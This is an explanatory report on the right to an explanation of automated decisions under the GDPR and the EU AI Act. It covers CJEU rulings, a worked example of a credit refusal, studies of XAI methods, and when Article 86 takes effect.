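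A company can no longer decide by itself to withhold an explanation because of trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule where a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case. SCHUFA's refusal to reveal its factors and weights would now have to go through the same procedure. CK's dispute returned to Vienna because, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes, the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the outcome to the national court.

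### One refusal explained in three ways

An invented example makes the standard easier to apply. A bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 50%. The model first adds up a total, z, and then converts it into a probability:

z = −1.4 + 1.5 × unemployed + 0.7 × savings under €5,000 + 0.6 × missed payments

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

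The first two factors count as 1 if true and 0 if false. The applicant is unemployed, has €2,000 in savings and has missed one payment. Her total is therefore 1.4, which gives an estimated risk of 80%, so the bank refuses her application.

If the bank sends her the two-line formula above, it has disclosed everything, but it would still very likely not satisfy the GDPR. The CJEU ruled out the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", and although this one is short by industry standards, most applicants do not know what to do with an exponential function. A specialist advising her would find the formula more useful than anything else the bank could send.

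The bank could instead list the weights, reporting that unemployment made up 54% of the points against her, low savings 25% and the missed payment 21%. She would then know which data counted and how much, and she could object if she never missed a payment. But she could not tell how close she came to approval or whether a change in one factor would have been enough. The bank would probably need to add the estimate and the cut-off. Dun & Bradstreet also described its weights, as "equal weighting", and this did not enable CK to understand her score.

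The counterfactual sentence is "If you had been employed, we would have approved the loan." This is true because a job would have lowered the applicant's risk to 48%, and the CJEU suggested that a court could accept this type of statement. It is also the easiest to understand. But on its own it omits two of the three facts that the bank used. The applicant would not learn that the bank had counted a missed payment against her, so she could not object if the record was wrong. She might also think that extra savings would have got the loan approved, although her risk would have stayed at 67%.

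A short paragraph could combine the last two. It would say that the bank estimated her risk at 80% and lends only up to a risk of 50%, and that it considered her unemployment, her savings and one missed payment, in that order of importance. It would add that she would have been approved if she had a job, but that more savings alone would not have been enough. This seems the safest answer to the judgment, and NL4XAI set out to generate this kind of text. The bank can write it with confidence because its formula is readable. If its model were a black box, the weights would come from an XAI method, and a wrong weight would put the bank in breach of the words "actually applied", however clear the paragraph was.

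### How legal experts judged existing explanations

State and colleagues asked GDPR specialists what they thought of the explanations that XAI methods produce. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of roughly half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a random forest trained on German credit data to refuse loans automatically, and its customers were laypeople.

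Every participant saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: SHAP charts for that customer, a table of similar customers the model would have accepted, and a pair of if-then rules, one for refusal and one for approval. A short text accompanied each. The experts judged the explanations for two customers, one the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had wrongly refused.

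The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The results on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method satisfied the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help the customer exercise their rights, which is also how the CJEU reasoned. Their answers differed little between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. They also raised the conflict of interest between a customer who wants to contest a refusal and a bank that would rather they did not.

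With nine participants, the study can show what kinds of objection lawyers raise but not how common they are. It supports the network's view that the raw output of XAI methods is not enough for laypeople. It cannot show that better prose would fix the problem, because part of the complaint was about missing content, and no participant saw a full explanation in prose or could ask questions. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful, so the experts did not have to consider CK's situation. In its judgment, the CJEU had in mind a statement that a person can grasp at once, but readers of the counterfactual table must work that statement out from the alternative customers it lists.

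State and colleagues also describe a project that came closer to the network's aims. In 2021, Huynh and colleagues worked with regulators to identify 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions, then built a demonstrator that generated text for eight of them. The demonstrator drew on records of how the decision came about, including how the bank had collected the data. Much of what the GDPR entitles people to know is information of this kind, which a method that only ranks a model's factors cannot provide.

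### The proposed changes to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would clarify that companies may automate a decision where the conditions of Article 22 hold, even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception can face the objection that automation was not necessary because a loan officer could have decided. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objects that the change moves Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions", which is how the CJEU read it in SCHUFA. The change would not in itself abolish the right to an explanation, since that comes from Article 15.

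The member states seem to have resisted the restructuring of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the national governments in the Council because it appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. Parliament has yet to adopt its position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that it should do so in February 2027, after which the two sides can start negotiating. Until they agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

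## The AI Act and network members' analysis of its right to explanation

The AI Act supports the NL4XAI network's claim more directly than the GDPR does. Article 86 of the Act is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making" and can apply even when a human made the final decision. The network could not yet rely on this right when it named the EU's AI regulation as a standard for validating XAI in its first report to the Commission, because the regulation was still a draft and the right was added late.

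### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no article on a right to explanation. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024) traces the first version to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which proposed it in September 2022. The committee wanted people to learn about the decision-making procedure, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The Council left the right out of the draft that its committee of ambassadors presented on 25 November 2022. Parliament put it back as Article 68(c) in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators kept it in their agreement that December. A corrected text of April 2024 renumbered it as Article 86, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

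The right became vaguer during the legislative process. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" and mentions neither parameters nor input data. An employer could argue that a candidate's qualifications and experience were the main elements, without disclosing how its software had scored them.

Luca Nannini, the network's doctoral researcher at Indra, had followed the earlier drafts with Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith. For their 2023 review, they collected government communications, reports, regulations and standards published in the EU, the US and the UK since 2018, identified common themes and compared them with research on XAI. In their view, the Council's draft had shifted the focus from users' demands for explanations to traceability and oversight. They presented the review at a conference in Chicago held from 12 to 15 June 2023, the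 same week that Parliament restored the right.

Their broader findings are less dated. Governments mostly treated explainability as a way to manage risk and relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is. US policy depended largely on self-regulation. The standards agency NIST published principles in 2021 that called for explanations to be meaningful and accurate, but its 2023 risk framework described no methods for producing them. The most thorough document was the 2020 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, which had separate parts for compliance teams, technical staff and managers. That guidance was voluntary, while the draft EU law that would bind companies contained little on what makes an explanation adequate.

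### Who owes an explanation to whom

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If an employer buys software to screen job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The articles on explanation concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring.

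| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions on its capabilities, limits and accuracy |
| 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

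Only Article 86 directly benefits the job applicant. Articles 13 and 14 help the employer's staff, who may come to understand the software well without telling the applicant anything.

The right in Article 86 has several conditions:

- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree.
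- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No exception or restriction in EU or national law applies.
- Other EU law does not already provide the right.

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists one more exclusion, for safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply. A provider can also argue under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people, as most applicant-screening software does.

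The first condition makes the right broader than the GDPR's. A decision "on the basis of" an AI system's output need not be solely automated, so an employer cannot avoid Article 86 by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The right is still narrower than the network's claim, because it does not cover applicants whom a recruiter rejects without using AI.

The last condition makes Article 86 a fallback. Suppose a bank's loan officer almost always follows an automated credit score. After the SCHUFA judgment, the applicant would probably have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, and would need Article 86 only for anything the GDPR doesn't cover. If the officer instead weighs the score against the applicant's accounts and a long interview, the GDPR may not cover the decision, and Article 86 becomes useful. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decision-making, argues in an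 analysis that the new right may have limited practical effect given the GDPR's. That seems right for fully automated refusals, particularly since the Court of Justice confirmed the GDPR right in 2025, but less so for the many decisions in which staff use AI as one source of advice.

A more serious problem is that the deployer may not know the answer. In *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, published by MediaLaws, Simona Demková gives the example of an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-free travellers. The officer could probably comply by stating that the search led to the refusal and that someone had manually checked the output. The traveller would learn nothing useful for a defence, and the officer could not tell whether the result came from discriminatory profiling.

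Demková overstates the gap a little, because Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer information for interpreting the system's output. But these instructions for use describe the system in general, not the particular refusal the traveller wants explained. She therefore proposes reading the provider's and deployer's duties together, so that deployers can ask the provider about a particular outcome. When a public authority makes the decision, she would also rely on its existing duty under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to give reasons, which must be good enough for the person to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

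The purpose of the right supports her reading. According to Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, likewise insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers must be able to challenge AI decisions effectively. The immigration officer's answer would fail that test, although no court has yet confirmed that this is the right test.

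### The hiring example

*Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem* (2024) studies how EU law treats the different needs that a rejected job applicant, a regulator and a judge have for an explanation. Nannini wrote the article with Jose M. Alonso-Moral, Alejandro Catalá, Manuel Lama and Senén Barro, all from Santiago de Compostela. They searched the EU's legislation database for binding rules on data, AI and online platforms, then coded each relevant provision by who gives the explanation, who receives it and what it concerns. An explanation could concern the data, the system's processing or the business choices behind it. They found that explainability has no single meaning across these laws.

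To show the consequences, they imagine an online platform that uses AI to advertise jobs and screen applicants. An auditor might investigate whether the platform recommends certain vacancies mainly to certain groups. Since the auditor works in confidence, the company can disclose a lot without losing trade secrets. The five suggest that a generalised additive model could help. Such a model calculates a separate effect for each factor and adds these effects up, so an auditor could see how the score changes with, say, years of experience. They acknowledge that this does not help much if the system is a complex neural network.

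The applicant wants to know how the system contributed to the rejection and which parts of their profile counted. For this, the article suggests LIME or an interactive tool in which applicants edit their profile and see how the result changes. Someone might discover that a language certificate would have got them through the screening and take the course before applying again. The same tool could help people game the system, for instance by adding keywords the model scores highly, and enough queries could reveal how a proprietary model works. The five also propose combining charts with natural language for readers of different backgrounds, in line with the network's grant text. They warn that these combinations can tire or overload people, so companies would have to test them.

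If rejected applicants sue for discrimination, the company may have to show an auditor the features its model uses and their weights. An explanation it generated earlier could then become evidence against it. The article points out that this gives companies a reason to avoid XAI, even though the AI Act is meant to encourage transparency. Part of this analysis relied on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

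The example usefully separates the three audiences, but the five did not test any explanation on applicants or auditors. Some of their suggestions for applicants are also doubtful, given LIME's errors on credit data and the trouble GDPR specialists had understanding XAI output. The article also discusses whether "input data" means the applicant's own details or the data used to train the model, a question that arose from Parliament's version of the right. Under the final wording, the company and the applicant would instead argue about what counts as a "main element".

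### Competing interests

Nannini's paper on Article 86 examines why the people involved might want more or less transparency. In April 2024, he searched the academic database Scopus for peer-reviewed work since 2016 on the right to explanation in the EU, and coded each paper's arguments and frictions. He then checked which frictions remained in the final AI Act. From this he built the Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions (TEFT) framework, which sets out what each group stands to gain and lose.

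| Group | What it wants | What can go wrong for it |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Protection of trade secrets, lower costs and less liability | Fines and a damaged reputation if they disclose too little; leaked secrets and legal claims if they disclose more |
| Oversight bodies | Protection of people's rights without discouraging innovation | High costs for experts, or too little expertise to judge an explanation |
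| Affected people | Enough understanding to contest a decision | No relevant explanation, or so much detail that they cannot find the relevant part |

The map shows why a company might choose a fluent but uninformative explanation, which meets the request at little cost and reveals nothing that a competitor or a claimant could use. According to Nannini, the Act makes this easier because it sets no clear standard for a sufficient explanation and no metrics for relevance, completeness or usefulness. He suggests that companies disclose selected parts of a model. For example, a bank could reveal how its credit model relates certain variables to each other and keep the rest secret. An applicant could then challenge an unfair pattern.

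TEFT groups providers and deployers together, which hides a conflict that matters for Article 86. The employer owes the applicant an explanation, but the software company has the information and wants to protect it. The employer may want much more disclosure than its supplier will allow. The contract between the two companies could therefore matter as much to the applicant as the choice of XAI method.

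Nannini also considers how detailed and accurate explanations should be in different settings. Developers who monitor their own system need a lot of detail, but it may only need to be roughly accurate. Regulators need both detail and accuracy because they may use the explanation to establish a breach. The paper is inconsistent about affected people. Its diagram recommends less detail to avoid overwhelming non-experts, while the text suggests that they may need more detail than developers or regulators. The network's work on dialogue offers a way to resolve this, because a system could start with a short answer and add detail when the applicant asks. Nannini presents TEFT as a conceptual tool that still needs empirical work, so it cannot show which of these interests prevails in practice.

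The standards meant to make the Act's requirements more precise are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, while the others were still in development. A provider that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers, so the remaining standards may determine how much explanation companies build into their systems.

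### Compliance without XAI methods

Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues (2023) found that companies can satisfy Articles 13 and 14 of the Act without any XAI method, so its transparency rules don't guarantee demand for the network's technology. They examined proctoring software, which monitors people during online exams for signs of cheating. As Nannini reports, they showed that thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could meet the requirements. The provider did not need a model that people can read directly either. Panigutti and colleagues also warned that XAI explanations can be unstable and can make people rely too much on an AI system's suggestions, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate these explanations.

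That last warning is relevant to Article 14. If the software flags a student for looking away from the screen, an invigilator who reads a confidently worded sentence about "suspicious eye movements" may be less inclined to watch the recording. A manual that gives the false alarm rate, together with a rule that someone must always check the recording, could protect the student better.

The finding weakens the network's case for automatically generated explanations under Articles 13 and 14, but not the case for plain language. Instructions for use are mostly text, but a technical writer can write them once for all customers, so there is little need for NLG. A single case study cannot show that documents are enough for every high-risk system, particularly one whose errors staff cannot check as easily as they can check a video recording.

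Article 86 is different because the person asks about an individual decision. The university would have to explain what the software contributed and why it decided that the student had cheated. If an invigilator saw the student reading notes in the recording, a short letter from the invigilator would probably be enough. XAI becomes more useful when the decision depends on something staff cannot check for themselves, such as a risk score calculated from hundreds of factors. NLG becomes more useful when many people ask, since an employer that screens out ten thousand applicants cannot easily write to each by hand. But the Act does not require companies to automate these letters.

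### When Article 86 takes effect

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the main rules for Annex III high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The legislators cited the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, three days after its publication in the Official Journal. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allow more time.

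The amendment did not change the wording of Article 86 or expressly postpone it. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless a listed exception sets another date. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to explanation formally already applies.

Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It depends on a system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. Even if Article 86 can apply without Article 6 because it refers to Annex III directly, the amended Article 111 creates a second obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act's rules on high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every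 system that an employer uses today falls into this group. A court could still read the provisions differently, but a rejected applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The exemption could also outlast the postponement. An employer that installs screening software in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 even in 2030. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Private employers could keep older software partly because of the exemption. Their applicants would then depend on the GDPR, which may not help them if a recruiter genuinely made the decision.
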